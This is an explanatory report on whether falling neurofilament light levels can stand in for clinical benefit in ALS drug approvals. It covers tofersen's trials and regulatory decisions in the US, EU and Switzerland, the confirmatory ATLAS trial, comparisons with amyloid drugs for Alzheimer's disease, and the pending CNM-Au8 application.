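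The other clinical measures tended to favour tofersen but were inconclusive. Among the faster progressors, breathing capacity fell by 14.3 percentage points on tofersen and 22.2 on placebo, but the confidence interval for the difference again included zero. Muscle strength was almost the same in both groups. Only one patient, who was on tofersen and had a history of heart disease, died during the 28 weeks, so the investigators could not compare survival.

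Tofersen's effects on the two markers were much clearer. SOD1 protein in the spinal fluid ended 38% lower than on placebo in the faster progressors and 34% lower across all patients. NfL began to fall around week 4 and levelled off by week 16.

Formal testing stopped when the primary endpoint failed, so the p-values below 0.0001 for both markers are only nominal. The FDA's later case study calls the fall in NfL statistically significant, a looser wording than the briefing document's, but the distinction hardly matters with an effect this large. The agency's statistical reviewer, Tristan Massie, doubted much of the case for tofersen but accepted that the drug lowers NfL, and he pointed out that an earlier part of the study had found the same effect.

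NfL fell further relative to placebo in the faster progressors, but the difference in function between tofersen and placebo was slightly larger in the slower ones. That difference was about half of the decline on placebo in the slower progressors and about a seventh in the faster ones. These two estimates are too imprecise to establish a pattern, but they don't support the idea that a larger fall in NfL brings a larger benefit.

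### Whether the trial could have missed a benefit

Biogen had planned the trial on the assumption that faster progressors would lose 24.7 points in 28 weeks on placebo and 4.8 on tofersen, a difference of about 20. Patients on placebo actually lost 8.1 points, so even a drug that stopped the disease completely could not have produced the planned difference.

The FDA's statisticians calculated that a new trial would need 12,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1.1 points. They kept Biogen's original assumption about how much patients vary. The width of the confidence interval from Biogen's trial implies that very roughly 2,000 participants would be enough, but that is still at least four times the number of Americans with SOD1-ALS. The statisticians concluded that tofersen has a very small effect, Biogen's trial was severely underpowered, or both.

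The criteria for faster progressors also worked poorly. Six of the 21 patients on placebo in that group scored at least as well at week 28 as at the start. NfL levels at the start of the trial predicted decline better than the patients' earlier rate of decline did, but Biogen had designed the trial before most of the research on NfL in ALS came out.

By chance, the faster progressors on tofersen also started with more NfL, a geometric mean of 122 picograms per millilitre against 93 on placebo, so they may have been heading for a steeper decline. But the placebo group had been losing slightly more points a month before the trial, which suggests the opposite. When Biogen reanalysed all 108 patients and adjusted for starting NfL, the difference in function rose to 2.1 points, with an interval from −0.3 to 4.5. The company had chosen this adjustment after seeing the data. FDA reviewers thought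 the adjustment made some scientific sense but warned that choices made at that stage can exaggerate an effect. They also said the original analysis was valid without it.

The trial may also have been too short. NfL reached its lowest level only at week 16, which left 12 weeks for the full effect to show up in patients' function. For a crude estimate of how much this matters, suppose that patients decline in proportion to their NfL, as in the simple model with drugs A and B. If tofersen had lowered NfL by 67% from the first day, the faster progressors would have lost 2.7 points instead of 8.1, a benefit of 5.4. If the reduction instead grew steadily from week 4 to week 16, the benefit by week 28 would be about 3.5 points. The observed benefit of 1.2 points is well below 3.5, but its confidence interval includes 3.5.

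VALOR was therefore a weak test of whether the fall in NfL meant slower decline. But all of these explanations came after the result, and most would have been just as easy to offer if tofersen did nothing for patients.

### The FDA's case for NfL

The FDA gave three grounds for accepting NfL: the drug's mechanism, the marker's prognostic value, and a correlation in VALOR between falling NfL and slower decline. It also weighed the severity and rarity of the disease and the lack of alternatives. The agency's clinical pharmacologists made most of the scientific case, and its statisticians disputed parts of it in the same briefing document.

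The mechanism is that tofersen lowers SOD1 protein, less of the protein means less damage to axons, and less damage means both less NfL in the blood and slower decline in patients. VALOR measured SOD1 protein and NfL, and both fell. We would expect NfL to fall if tofersen protects axons, and nothing in the drug's known action suggests that it clears NfL from the blood faster, as drug B does. NfL also fell in the spinal fluid, which counts against faster clearance from the blood as the explanation, though not conclusively, since doctors inject tofersen into the spinal fluid.

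The links to patients' function are less certain. The SOD1 test measured normal and mutant protein together, so it could not show how much of the toxic form had gone. Lowering a suspect protein also does not always help. Alzforum's *Antisense ALS Drug Nudges Outcomes, But Misses Primary* describes tominersen, an antisense drug for Huntington's disease that halved the level of its target protein and still failed in a late-stage trial. The fall in NfL is better evidence of a benefit inside the nervous system than a fall in the target protein alone. But a drug might protect some axons without saving enough of them, or saving them soon enough, for patients to notice.

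To assess the prognostic evidence, the clinical pharmacologists pooled published studies and found a correlation of 0.51 between blood NfL and the rate of decline, similar to the cohort results above. They also found that, among the 33 placebo patients who completed VALOR, those with more NfL at the start lost more function, even after adjustment for other predictors. This matters because the large cohorts had included hardly anyone with SOD1-ALS. However, the group was small, and its patients, like those in the cohorts, had not taken the drug.

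The correlation between changes in NfL and changes in function bears more directly on the question, but it was weak. Buracchio's slides include Massie's figure of −0.21 for the faster progressors. Patients whose NfL fell further tended to decline less, but the correlation accounts for only about 4% of the variation in decline. The clinical pharmacologists found the clearest relationship in patients who started with high NfL, where a benefit should be easiest to see. The statisticians replied that this result may depend on analysis choices, such as the scale used for NfL and the variables adjusted for. They also noted that even a strong correlation within both arms of a trial may not be enough to support a surrogate.

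Biogen argued in its *Briefing Document* that reductions in neurofilament "preceded and predicted" the slowing of decline. The timing fits, since average scores in the two arms of VALOR began to separate after week 8, some weeks after NfL started to fall. But a blood marker that responds quickly would change first even if it were unrelated to a later change in function.

### The causal-inference analysis

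Biogen also tried to estimate how much of tofersen's effect on function ran through NfL, using data from all 108 patients. The analysis divides each treated patient's change in function into three parts:

change on tofersen = natural decline + effect through NfL + effect by other routes

Natural decline is what would have happened to the same patient on placebo. Nobody can observe that, so the analysts estimated it in steps:

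1. From the placebo group, they worked out how NfL at week 16 depends on a patient's age and starting NfL.
2. From the same group, they worked out how the loss of function by week 28 depends on starting NfL, the change in NfL and other characteristics, such as breathing capacity and earlier rate of decline.
3. They used both relationships to predict each tofersen patient's NfL and function without the drug. The gap between predicted and actual NfL is the reduction they attributed to tofersen.
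4. They then estimated how much of the gap in function grows with the reduction in NfL and how much does not.

For a patient who started at about 97 picograms per millilitre, each 10-picogram reduction at week 16 was associated with 0.8 points less decline at week 28 (p = 0.004). At that rate, halving the patient's NfL would mean nearly 4 points less decline. The analysis projected an average treatment effect of 3.8 points if the two groups had started out equal, compared with 2.1 in Biogen's revised analysis of the trial. Using NfL readings from weeks 20, 24 and 28 gave similar figures of 0.7 to 1.1 points per 10 picograms. Week 12 readings gave 0.4 points, which was not statistically significant.

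The clinical pharmacologists took this as evidence that the size of the fall in NfL can predict the size of the benefit. The statisticians thought it could generate hypotheses but not confirm them. Biogen had built the model after unblinding, and its validity depended on the chosen equations and variables rather than on randomisation. Its estimate of natural decline came from a few dozen patients on placebo. The model also assumed that results varied equally among patients in the faster and slower groups, although the unexplained variance on placebo was 26.6 in one and 4.7 in the other. It treated missing patients as missing purely by chance, including one who had died. It was unclear whether Biogen had checked the model's predictions against data from outside the trial.

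The statisticians objected that the model treated its predictions of untreated NfL as exact and so understated its own uncertainty. In response, the clinical pharmacologists reran the model a thousand times with random error added, and the estimated effect of NfL came out about 8% stronger. That is reassuring about the size of the estimate, but it doesn't answer the objection, which was about its margin of error.

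Another difficulty, which no choice of model could remove, was that the trial found no clear effect on function. The FDA's statisticians said this made it hard to judge whether an effect on the marker predicts an effect on function. The usual alternative, estimating what share of a drug's benefit the marker explains, fails too, because no benefit had been established.

The strongest parts of the FDA's case were therefore the biology of the disease and the size of the fall in NfL. The agency openly accepted more risk than usual, citing its 2019 draft guidance, under which a somewhat greater chance of a false positive may be acceptable when the alternative is to delay or reject an effective drug for an unmet need.

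### The advisory committee's votes

The FDA put the evidence to its advisory committee on nervous system drugs on 22 March 2023. NeurologyLive's *FDA AdComm on tofersen supports NfL as strong surrogate end point* reports that 23 of the 26 members of the public who spoke were patients, relatives or advocates in favour of approval. They included members of one family that had lost 22 people to SOD1-ALS.

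In the first vote, all nine voting members of the committee agreed that the evidence was sufficient to conclude that a reduction in NfL in patients on tofersen is reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit. According to the FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Peripheral and Central Nervous System Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2023), they acknowledged that VALOR had missed its goals but found the effects on SOD1 protein and NfL unequivocal and took them as a sign of less injury to neurons. Many also stressed that another placebo-controlled trial in patients with symptoms was not feasible because the disease is so rare.

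Klaus Romero of the Critical Path Institute, a member of the panel, argued that the question was only whether NfL was a reasonably likely predictor, not whether it had been fully validated. BioSpace's *FDA Adcomm Backs Accelerated Approval of Biogen's Tofersen in SOD1-ALS* quotes him as saying that "epistemic needs should never trump the ethical considerations." Patients did need a treatment, since none of the three drugs already approved for ALS in general targeted SOD1, and most patients kept getting worse on them. That need is a good reason to accept weaker evidence, but it doesn't make NfL a better predictor.

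The second vote was on whether the clinical data, supported by the markers, provided convincing evidence that tofersen is effective. Here the committee could also consider early results from the open-label extension, in which everyone received the drug. Three members voted yes, five voted no and one abstained. Those who voted no pointed to the failed primary endpoint, and a couple of them said the evidence met the standard for accelerated approval but not for traditional approval. Those who voted yes saw signs of a strong clinical benefit. One of them also cited the seriousness of the disease, and another worried that insurers might not pay for a drug with only accelerated approval. Some of the disagreement was over the word "convincing", which members would have preferred to replace with the legal phrase "substantial evidence of effectiveness", according to NeurologyLive's *FDA approves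 tofersen first SOD1 ALS therapy*.

The two votes are consistent, because someone can think a benefit is likely without thinking it has been shown. But the unanimous vote on NfL depends on the belief that VALOR was too small or too short to detect the benefit. If a large, long trial had found the same difference of 1.2 points, that would have been strong evidence that tofersen helps patients less than its effect on NfL suggests.

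The committee also weighed harms that NfL would not show. Serious side effects affected 18% of patients on tofersen in VALOR and 14% on placebo, mostly because of the disease. Across VALOR and its extension, though, four patients on tofersen had serious inflammation of the spinal cord. One lost the use of their legs and recovered within two months of stopping the drug. Other patients had inflammation around the brain and spinal cord or raised pressure in the skull. The FDA thought many of these problems came from the spinal injections rather than the drug. The committee members agreed that the likely benefits outweighed the risks, given how devastating the disease is.

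### An acceptance tied to one drug

The FDA granted accelerated approval the following month, citing the fall in NfL. As a condition of approval, Biogen had to complete ATLAS, a placebo-controlled trial in people who carry a SOD1 mutation but have no symptoms yet. Fagan, in *FDA Grants Accelerated Approval for Tofersen*, compared the decision with the one on aducanumab, a Biogen drug for Alzheimer's disease that the agency had approved almost two years earlier, also because of a change in a biomarker.

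The FDA ruled that VALOR had provided the required substantial evidence of an effect on NfL, because the trial was well controlled and the effect was large and consistent. The agency counted the fall in SOD1 protein as confirmatory evidence.

Some in the field read the decision broadly. A statement in ALS News Today's *FDA approves tofersen, now Qalsody, as treatment for SOD1-ALS* welcomed a "consensus" that neurofilament can serve as a surrogate in SOD1-ALS and predicted faster drug development for ALS. BioCentury's *With tofersen approval, neurofilament becomes 'anchor' biomarker in ALS* (2023) was more cautious, expecting no flood of approvals based on NfL but seeing a possible route to approval for companies whose clinical results were "less than pristine".

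The FDA's own position is narrower than either reading, because it accepted NfL "in the context of the tofersen program". Under its general rule, acceptance for one drug does not automatically carry over to others. The limit fits the evidence, since only the prognostic studies apply to ALS patients in general. The mechanism is specific to SOD1, and the correlation and the causal model come from patients on tofersen. A company with a different ALS drug could cite the same prognostic studies, but it would need its own reasons to think its drug lowers NfL by protecting nerve fibres.

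## Tofersen after approval: long-term results and the duty to confirm

By the time the FDA approved tofersen, most of the VALOR patients were taking it in an open-label extension, and Biogen had started ATLAS, the trial meant to confirm the benefit. The extension finished in August 2024, and its results appeared in December 2025. They strengthen the evidence that tofersen slows the disease, but they aren't conclusive. ATLAS was still running in late 2026.

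### Early and delayed treatment compared

After week 28 of VALOR, all participants could take tofersen. *Long-Term Tofersen in SOD1 Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* (Miller, Cudkowicz and colleagues, 2025) compared the 72 patients who had received it from the start with the 36 who had spent the first six months on placebo. Late starters should catch up once they take the drug if it only relieves symptoms, but they should stay behind if it slows the loss of nerve cells, because what they lost on placebo mostly doesn't come back.

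The results below for function, breathing, strength and NfL are changes from the start of VALOR to week 148, nearly three years later. The survival results use the full follow-up of up to 276 weeks.

| | Early start | Delayed start | Comparison (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALSFRS-R points lost | 9.9 | 13.5 | 3.6 fewer (−1.2 to 8.4) |
| Breathing capacity lost (percentage points) | 13.8 | 18.1 | 4.3 fewer (−6.6 to 15.2) |
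| Muscle strength score lost | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.06 less (−0.12 to 0.23) |
| Fall in blood NfL | 67% | 64% | not reported |
| Death or permanent ventilation | | | hazard ratio 0.64 (0.28 to 1.46) |
| Death | | | hazard ratio 0.52 (0.20 to 1.36) |

The early-start group did better on every clinical measure in the table, but all the confidence intervals are consistent with no difference. Quality-of-life results were mixed, with two scales favouring the early-start group and a fatigue scale favouring the delayed-start group.

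NfL also fell in the delayed group after those patients switched to tofersen, and it stayed low in both groups. Swissmedic's *Swiss Public Assessment Report Qalsody* (2026) describes an interim analysis in which the delayed group's NfL fell by 44% after the switch. Similar NfL levels at week 148 are compatible with a lasting gap in function, because NfL reflects current damage while the ALSFRS-R reflects all the damage so far.

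The timing of that gap is also encouraging. In the one-year results, published in 2022, early starters had lost 6.0 points and delayed starters 9.5, a difference of 3.5 with an interval from 0.4 to 6.7. Over the next 96 weeks each group lost only about 4 more points, so the gap barely changed. A drug that slows the disease would produce this pattern, with the gap opening while one group was on placebo or waiting for tofersen to take full effect, and then staying about the same.

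### Dropout, low power and a striking subgroup result

Six extra months of treatment is a small difference after three years, and Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the study was too small to detect its effect reliably. But the comparison keeps the original random assignment. Patients knew they were taking tofersen in the extension, but neither they nor the staff knew who had started on placebo, so expectations are unlikely to explain a gap between the groups.

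Dropout is a bigger problem. Of the 108 patients, 95 entered the extension and 46 completed it, 34 from the early group (47%) and 12 from the delayed group (33%). Most of the others left because they died, got worse or withdrew consent. At week 148 the researchers had ALSFRS-R scores for 46 patients in the early group and only 13 in the delayed group. They filled in the rest with multiple imputation, which replaces each missing score with a range of plausible values based on the patient's other data.

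If patients left because they had begun to decline unusually fast, the imputed scores are too good. Tofersen would then look more effective than it is in any comparison with untreated patients. The comparison between the two groups might instead hide a benefit, because more of the delayed group is missing. But the reasons for leaving could differ between the groups, and Swissmedic concluded that the resulting bias was unpredictable.

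The survival advantage shrank with longer follow-up. At an interim analysis in January 2022, when 20 patients had died or gone onto permanent ventilation, the hazard ratio was 0.36 for that combined outcome (confidence interval 0.14 to 0.94) and 0.27 for death alone. The final hazard ratios are 0.64 and 0.52, respectively. Some shrinkage is natural when both groups take the same drug for years, but chance can also exaggerate an estimate based on only 20 events.

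Miller and colleagues split the patients into two subgroups at the median starting NfL level, 75.6 picograms per millilitre. In the subgroup with more NfL, the median time to death or permanent ventilation was 253.6 weeks for early starters and 76.0 weeks for delayed starters. In Biogen's press release *The Journal of the American Medical Association (JAMA) Neurology Publishes Long Term* (2025), one of the trial's leaders described the difference as a 3.4-year extension of event-free survival from starting six months earlier.

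That figure deserves little weight. By week 234 the researchers were still following only four of the subgroup's 38 early starters and one of its 16 delayed starters. The 95% interval for the early group's median starts at 95 weeks and has no upper limit. The hazard ratio was 0.47, with an interval from 0.19 to 1.18, so even in this subgroup the data are compatible with no benefit from starting earlier. In the half with less NfL, the hazard ratio of 2.03 favored the later start, but there were so few events that the interval ran from 0.22 to nearly 19.

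The long follow-up also provided more data on harms. Nine of the 104 patients who took tofersen in VALOR or its extension (8.7%) had ten serious neurological events between them. Four were inflammation of the spinal cord, three were swelling of the optic nerve or raised pressure in the skull, two were meningitis without an infection, and one was inflammation of nerve roots. All resolved, and two led patients to stop the drug. About 80% of patients had a clearly raised white cell count in their spinal fluid at some point. Most had no symptoms from this, and doctors do not yet understand how the raised counts relate to the serious events.

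### Comparisons with past patients

Comparing early and delayed starters measures only the benefit of starting sooner. To estimate tofersen's whole effect, researchers have to compare treated patients with people who never took it. Miller and colleagues calculate that ALS patients in general would lose 22 to 34 ALSFRS-R points over 148 weeks, compared with 9.9 and 13.5 in the trial's two groups. They also note that patients with SOD1-ALS typically live for about 2.3 years after their first symptoms, while more than half of the trial's participants had neither died nor needed permanent ventilation by the end of follow-up.

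These comparisons favour tofersen by a wide margin, but the groups are not directly comparable. SOD1-ALS varies enormously with the mutation, and people with the fastest disease may die or become too ill before they can enrol in a trial. The typical participant had symptoms for about a year before enrolling, and one had them for 12 years. Survival counted from the first symptom therefore looks better in a trial than among patients in general.

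It is fairer to compare patients with the same mutation. Carriers of A5V usually live 12 to 14 months after their first symptoms. In the trial, the median disease duration, counted up to death, withdrawal or the end of the study, was 15.4 months among the six carriers who started tofersen late and 23.2 months among the 11 who started early. This difference is consistent with a real but limited benefit, although the groups are very small.

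The delayed group's decline on tofersen can also be compared with its earlier decline on placebo. On placebo, these patients lost 5.8 points in 28 weeks, or 0.9 a month. On tofersen, between week 52 and week 148, they lost about 0.2 a month. Patients in the lowest quarter for NfL in the large cohort of Benatar and colleagues declined twice as fast as that. Some of the slowing must be due to patients with fast disease dying or leaving, but it is hard to believe that dropout explains all of it.

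Some patients also got stronger, which is very unusual in ALS. At week 148, muscle strength had held steady or improved in 27% of early starters and 11% of delayed starters. Biogen's team used a model of decline from an earlier trial of another ALS drug to simulate a million trials of 72 untreated patients. The calculated chance that 27% would improve within a year was zero.

However, that earlier trial enrolled ALS patients in general, so the simulation does not represent people with slow SOD1 mutations. Among early starters, 50% of the half with lower NfL maintained or gained strength, compared with 7% of the half with higher NfL. Among delayed starters, the figures were 13% and 8%. The gains were therefore concentrated in patients whose disease was slow to begin with. The difference between 50% and 13% still suggests that early treatment helped that group, though it is one of many subgroup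 comparisons.

Doctors have also reported on patients treated outside the trials. Wiesenfarth and colleagues (2024) followed 24 patients in Germany, and Sabatelli and colleagues (2024) followed 17 in Italy. *Tofersen treatment leads to sustained stabilization of disease in SOD1 ALS* (Smith, McCoy-Gross and colleagues, 2025) describes a third series, which is less independent because its authors include two leaders of tofersen research at Washington University. According to Swissmedic, the real-world studies it reviewed showed relative stabilisation, with some improvement in function or quality of life. None of the three series had a randomised control group, which matters because ALS can pause without treatment, and patients who start a drug after a few bad months may do better anyway.

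The extension was not independent of the company either. According to WashU Medicine's *New ALS drug stabilizes decline with a trend toward improved strength*, Biogen funded it, several Biogen employees are among the authors, and the lead author has received consulting fees from the company. Miller and colleagues conclude that the data "demonstrated the benefit of tofersen", which is a stronger claim than their confidence intervals justify. It would be more accurate to say that tofersen probably slows the disease, by an unknown amount.

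### Decisions in Europe and Switzerland

The European Union authorised tofersen in May 2024, before the extension had finished. The European Medicines Agency's *New treatment for rare motor neurone disease recommended for approval* explains that the agency's expert committee relied on the "totality of evidence", including how the drug works, its effects in animals with a SOD1 mutation, the markers and the clinical data. The agency acknowledged that the main trial had failed to show an effect at 28 weeks, but thought other measurements, especially the long-term data, indicated that tofersen may slow the disease.

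NfL had a smaller role in this decision than in the American one. The European committee could treat the fall in NfL as a sign of less nerve damage and weigh it with the other evidence, without deciding whether NfL could serve as a surrogate for function.

The duties that followed approval also differed, with the EU emphasising continuous evidence collection and the American system depending more on one confirmatory trial. The EU authorised tofersen under "exceptional circumstances", a route for medicines on which companies cannot obtain complete data, in this case because the disease is so rare. EMA's *Qalsody* lists what Biogen must provide, including more long-term data, yearly reports from a patient registry and a study in people without symptoms. The agency reviews any new information every year.

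Swissmedic was more sceptical. Biogen applied for an ordinary authorisation in March 2024, but the Swiss agency granted only a temporary one, in December 2025. It wrote that NfL was not a validated surrogate and that VALOR gave no grounds to conclude that lowering NfL can translate into a clinical benefit. It treated the NfL analyses as unplanned because of a late change to the analysis plan, although the FDA had counted NfL among VALOR's planned secondary measures. Swissmedic authorised the drug because of clinical data from the extension at one year and from real-world studies, so it put more trust in uncontrolled or partly controlled clinical results than in a large, randomised effect on NfL.

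Swissmedic also raised a biological objection. Tofersen lowers the normal form of the SOD1 enzyme, which healthy cells use, as well as the mutant form. NfL mainly reflects the death of motor neurons, so it might not show harm from a shortage that made them work less well without killing them. Nobody has shown that this happens in patients. It would be the kind of harm Fleming and DeMets described, which affects the outcome through a pathway that doesn't involve the marker.

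By December 2025, Biogen counted approvals in 44 countries, some of them conditional.

### How ATLAS works

ATLAS tests whether treating SOD1 carriers before they have symptoms can delay or prevent ALS. *Design of a Randomized, Placebo-Controlled, Phase 3 Trial of Tofersen* (Benatar, Wuu and colleagues, 2022) describes the trial. The investigators recruited adults with mutations that nearly always cause ALS and make it progress quickly. Participants' blood NfL had to be below 44 picograms per millilitre at the start.

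Participants then have their NfL measured every month. They can enter the randomised part of the trial when their level reaches 44 and has risen by at least 10 since they joined, provided they still have no symptoms and doctors find no other cause. The trial requires the rise of 10 because NfL increases with age, so an older carrier might pass 44 without any disease. Participants and doctors learn only whether the level has crossed the threshold.

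The threshold comes from Pre-fALS, a study that has followed people at genetic risk of ALS since 2007. In carriers of fast SOD1 mutations, NfL rose 6 to 12 months before symptoms began. The researchers fitted a curve to these data and chose a level at which fewer than 5% of people who crossed it would still be free of ALS a year later. On average, symptoms should begin three to four months after the crossing. Screening takes about a month of that time, so a participant on placebo could expect only two or three more months without symptoms.

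This makes a very small trial possible. The plan was to randomise about 28 people equally to tofersen or placebo and count how many in each group develop ALS within 12 months. A case counts only if a neurologist finds symptoms or signs that definitely indicate the disease and three experts who don't know the person's treatment agree. The panel is needed because anyone who develops ALS can switch to open-label tofersen, which gives participants a reason to report symptoms early.

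ATLAS will succeed on its main measure if the results, combined with a prior that favours neither group, give at least a 90% probability that tofersen lowers the risk of developing ALS within a year. For example, if each group had 14 people and 13 of those on placebo developed ALS, the trial would succeed with 10 or fewer cases on tofersen. A conventional one-sided exact test of 13 against 10 gives a p-value of about 0.16, so the standard is lenient and a narrow success would leave plenty of doubt. A result such as 13 against 4 would leave very little doubt.

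The trial stopped recruiting in March 2025 with 158 participants, most of whom were not expected under the trial plan to reach randomisation. DataLookout's *A Study of BIIB067 (Tofersen) Initiated in Clinically Presymptomatic Adults*, a March 2026 copy of the trial's registry record, gives estimated dates of August 2027 for the main results to be complete and April 2028 for the end of the study. NIH's *New blood-based biomarkers predict when ALS symptoms will emerge* (2026) confirmed in July that the trial was still under way. Tofersen will therefore have been on the American market for more than four years before anyone knows whether its confirmatory trial succeeded.

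### Whether success would validate NfL

A clear success in ATLAS would show that tofersen delays ALS in carriers whose NfL has started to rise. It would less clearly confirm the benefit for patients who already have symptoms, the group for whom the FDA approved the drug, because treatment might work before many motor neurons have died and do little afterwards. Teresa Buracchio of the FDA told the advisory committee that a "clear signal" in ATLAS could provide the needed confirmation, according to Citeline's *Accelerated Approval*, and that getting it from the VALOR extension "could be a little more tricky". She was right about the extension, whose later results had wide confidence intervals. Inferring a benefit in patients from one in carriers is reasonable because the drug and the toxic protein are the same, but it is still an extrapolation.

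The placebo group will test whether a rise in NfL predicts ALS. If nearly everyone in that group develops the disease within a year, then it does, at least in carriers of mutations that cause fast-progressing ALS. That would help doctors choose when to treat, but it would not show that lowering NfL prevents ALS.

ATLAS can help answer that second question because it also measures how NfL changes under treatment. If tofersen lowers NfL and delays ALS, ATLAS will have shown both effects in one randomised trial, which VALOR could not do. That result would add a single point to the plot of treatment effects that Buyse and colleagues use to judge a surrogate, and it would come from about 28 people taking one drug. It would strengthen the case for using NfL as a surrogate in trials of tofersen, and perhaps of similar drugs that act on SOD1.

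Failure would be harder to interpret. If NfL fell by half but people still developed ALS just as often and as soon, that would be serious evidence against using NfL as a surrogate. But treatment might have come too late, since symptoms were only months away and tofersen takes about 16 weeks to bring NfL to its lowest level. Future trials may be able to start treatment sooner. In July 2026, researchers from Pre-fALS reported that a panel of 19 blood proteins, including NfL, could predict symptom onset with an average error of about 18 months.

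### The record of accelerated approval

ATLAS had been recruiting for almost two years when the FDA approved tofersen. Many companies with accelerated approvals started their confirmatory trials late, and the FDA had trouble removing drugs that failed them. In 2019, for example, a large trial found that Makena, which the agency had approved in 2011 to prevent premature birth, worked no better than placebo. The drug stayed on the market until April 2023.

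Congress strengthened the rules in December 2022 with the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, which lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before approval. The agency must also set conditions for the trial by the time it approves the drug, and these can include enrolment targets and a completion date. The company must report progress every six months, and the FDA has a faster procedure for withdrawing approval. These rules address delay, but they can't make a trial in a rare disease large or guarantee that it measures what patients care about.

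Cancer drugs show why the choice of endpoint matters. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) studied 46 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017, so that each had at least five years of follow-up. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of them (43%), yet the FDA had converted 29 (63%) to regular approval. Ten had been withdrawn, and seven still had accelerated approval.

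At least nine of the conversions therefore came without a demonstrated gain in survival or quality of life. These drugs may still have helped patients, since some trials were too small or too short to show longer survival, and patients in the control group may have received the drug later. But in many cases the confirmatory trial had measured another surrogate, such as the time until a tumour grew, so "confirmed" can refer to a second proxy. ATLAS is better in this respect because its main endpoint is the disease itself.

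### Aducanumab and later amyloid drugs

The FDA approved aducanumab in June 2021 because it removed amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen had run two large trials of the same design, EMERGE and ENGAGE, and stopped both early when an interim analysis suggested they would fail. On an 18-point scale of memory and daily function, the final data showed that patients on the high dose declined 0.39 points less than those on placebo in EMERGE and 0.03 points more in ENGAGE. The drug removed a large amount of amyloid in both trials.

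None of the FDA's outside advisers voted that the evidence showed aducanumab to be effective. The agency then granted accelerated approval based on the drug's effect on amyloid, which it had not asked them to consider. It gave Biogen about nine years to complete a confirmatory trial. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, largely restricted coverage to patients in clinical trials, and few people took the drug. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would discontinue aducanumab and end the confirmatory trial, ENVISION, before the trial had established whether the drug was effective. The company said its reasons were unrelated to safety or efficacy.

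Two later antibodies did slow decline. In a trial of 1,795 people, patients on lecanemab, from Eisai and Biogen, worsened by 1.21 points over 18 months on the same scale, compared with 1.66 on placebo, a 27% smaller decline. The FDA had given lecanemab accelerated approval based on amyloid reduction in January 2023 and converted it to traditional approval that July. Eli Lilly's donanemab slowed decline by about 29% in a trial of 1,736 people, and the FDA approved it in 2024. Both drugs can cause swelling and bleeding in the brain, and doctors disagree about whether patients would notice a difference of half a point.

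Other drugs that lowered amyloid did not help. Roche's gantenerumab removed less of it than the company had expected and failed in two large trials in 2022. Merck's verubecestat, which blocks an enzyme involved in making amyloid, modestly reduced the amount in the brain, but in one trial patients on the higher dose did worse than those on placebo.

The judgement that removing amyloid was reasonably likely to help looks better now than it did in 2021, at least for antibodies that clear most of the plaque. But the benefit has been modest even when amyloid fell dramatically, and not every way of lowering amyloid has helped. Because Biogen ended ENVISION, nobody is likely to find out whether aducanumab itself worked.

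## CNM-Au8: a pending application based partly on neurofilament

In October 2026 the FDA received an application for CNM-Au8, another ALS drug whose makers want approval because of its effect on NfL. Clene, a company in Salt Lake City, developed it for ALS in general, not for one inherited form. As with tofersen, the main trial missed its goal for patients' function. But CNM-Au8 lowered NfL by only about 10% relative to placebo, compared with 60% for tofersen.

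### Gold nanocrystals and cell energy

CNM-Au8 is a suspension of gold nanocrystals that patients drink. Cells make their fuel, ATP, through reactions that turn a molecule called NADH into NAD+. The nanocrystals speed up that conversion, which should give impaired nerve cells more energy. *Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis*, a 2025 review of treatments, describes laboratory studies in which more motor neurons survived with the drug and treated mice with a SOD1 mutation lived longer and moved better.

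CNM-Au8 targets energy failure, whereas tofersen targets a known genetic cause of ALS. Energy failure is only one of several problems in ALS, and it could be as much a result of the damage as a cause. If CNM-Au8 works, it might help most patients instead of the 2% tofersen is meant for. But its mechanism gives less reason than tofersen's to expect that a fall in NfL reflects slower disease.

The first ALS trial of CNM-Au8, RESCUE-ALS, enrolled 45 Australians. According to *New developments and opportunities in drugs being trialed for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*, it missed its primary endpoint, an electrical estimate of how many working connections remain between nerves and muscle. However, fewer patients on the drug lost 6 ALSFRS-R points, and in the open-label follow-up, patients who had started on the drug had a 70% lower risk of death than those who had started on placebo. These were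 secondary findings in a very small trial.

### The HEALEY trial

The larger test was part of the HEALEY ALS Platform Trial, which tests several drugs under one protocol and pools their placebo groups. *CNM-Au8 in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* (Berry, Swenson and colleagues, 2025) reports that 61 patients took 60 mg a day, 59 took 30 mg and 41 took placebo for 24 weeks. The analysis added 123 placebo patients from the platform's other drug tests.

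The primary endpoint combined function and survival into a disease rate ratio, in which a value below 1 favours the drug. The ratio for both doses together was 0.97, with a 95% credible interval from 0.78 to 1.18, so the disease may have progressed from 22% slower to 18% faster on the drug. The probability that the drug slowed the disease was 65%. Results on three planned secondary endpoints (a combined ranking of function and survival, breathing capacity, and survival without permanent ventilation) also suggested neither benefit nor harm.

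*Efficacy and safety of CNM-Au8 in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (RESCUE-ALS study)* suggests that 24 weeks may be too short because the body absorbs the drug slowly. The trial showed little effect at 24 weeks and more at 36. This explanation is possible, but the investigators proposed it after seeing the results.

Clene instead drew attention to survival at the 30 mg dose. BioSpace's *Clene’s ALS Add-On Misses Mark in HEALEY Trial* reports that the risk of death was at least 90% lower after adjustment in exploratory analyses planned in advance. But Alzforum counts only three deaths on placebo and one on the drug.

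### The effect on NfL

Clene (2023) announced the NfL result in June. Over 24 weeks, average NfL fell by about 2% on the drug and rose by about 8% on placebo. The ratio between the groups was 0.905 (95% confidence interval 0.822 to 0.996, p = 0.040), and the interval corresponds to a reduction of 0.4% to 18% relative to placebo. Most of the gap came from the rise in the 41 placebo patients. That rise is not unusual in itself, since NfL rose by about 1% a month in the cohort of Benatar and colleagues.

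The trial plan specified serum, the fluid left after blood clots, as the main sample for measuring NfL. Clene announced a result from plasma, which laboratories take from unclotted blood, while the serum analysis was still under way. Its later announcements have kept citing the plasma figure. The company also reported reductions of 12 to 14% in three higher-risk groups, but it chose those groups after the trial.

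In December, Clene (2023) reported that after 76 weeks NfL was 16% lower in patients who had started on 30 mg than in those who had started on placebo (interval 2% to 28%). The company called this analysis post hoc, but *ALS Biomarkers of Neurodegeneration, Astrogliosis, and Inflammation* (Sepassi, Berry et al.) describes the open-label NfL analysis as "pre-planned".

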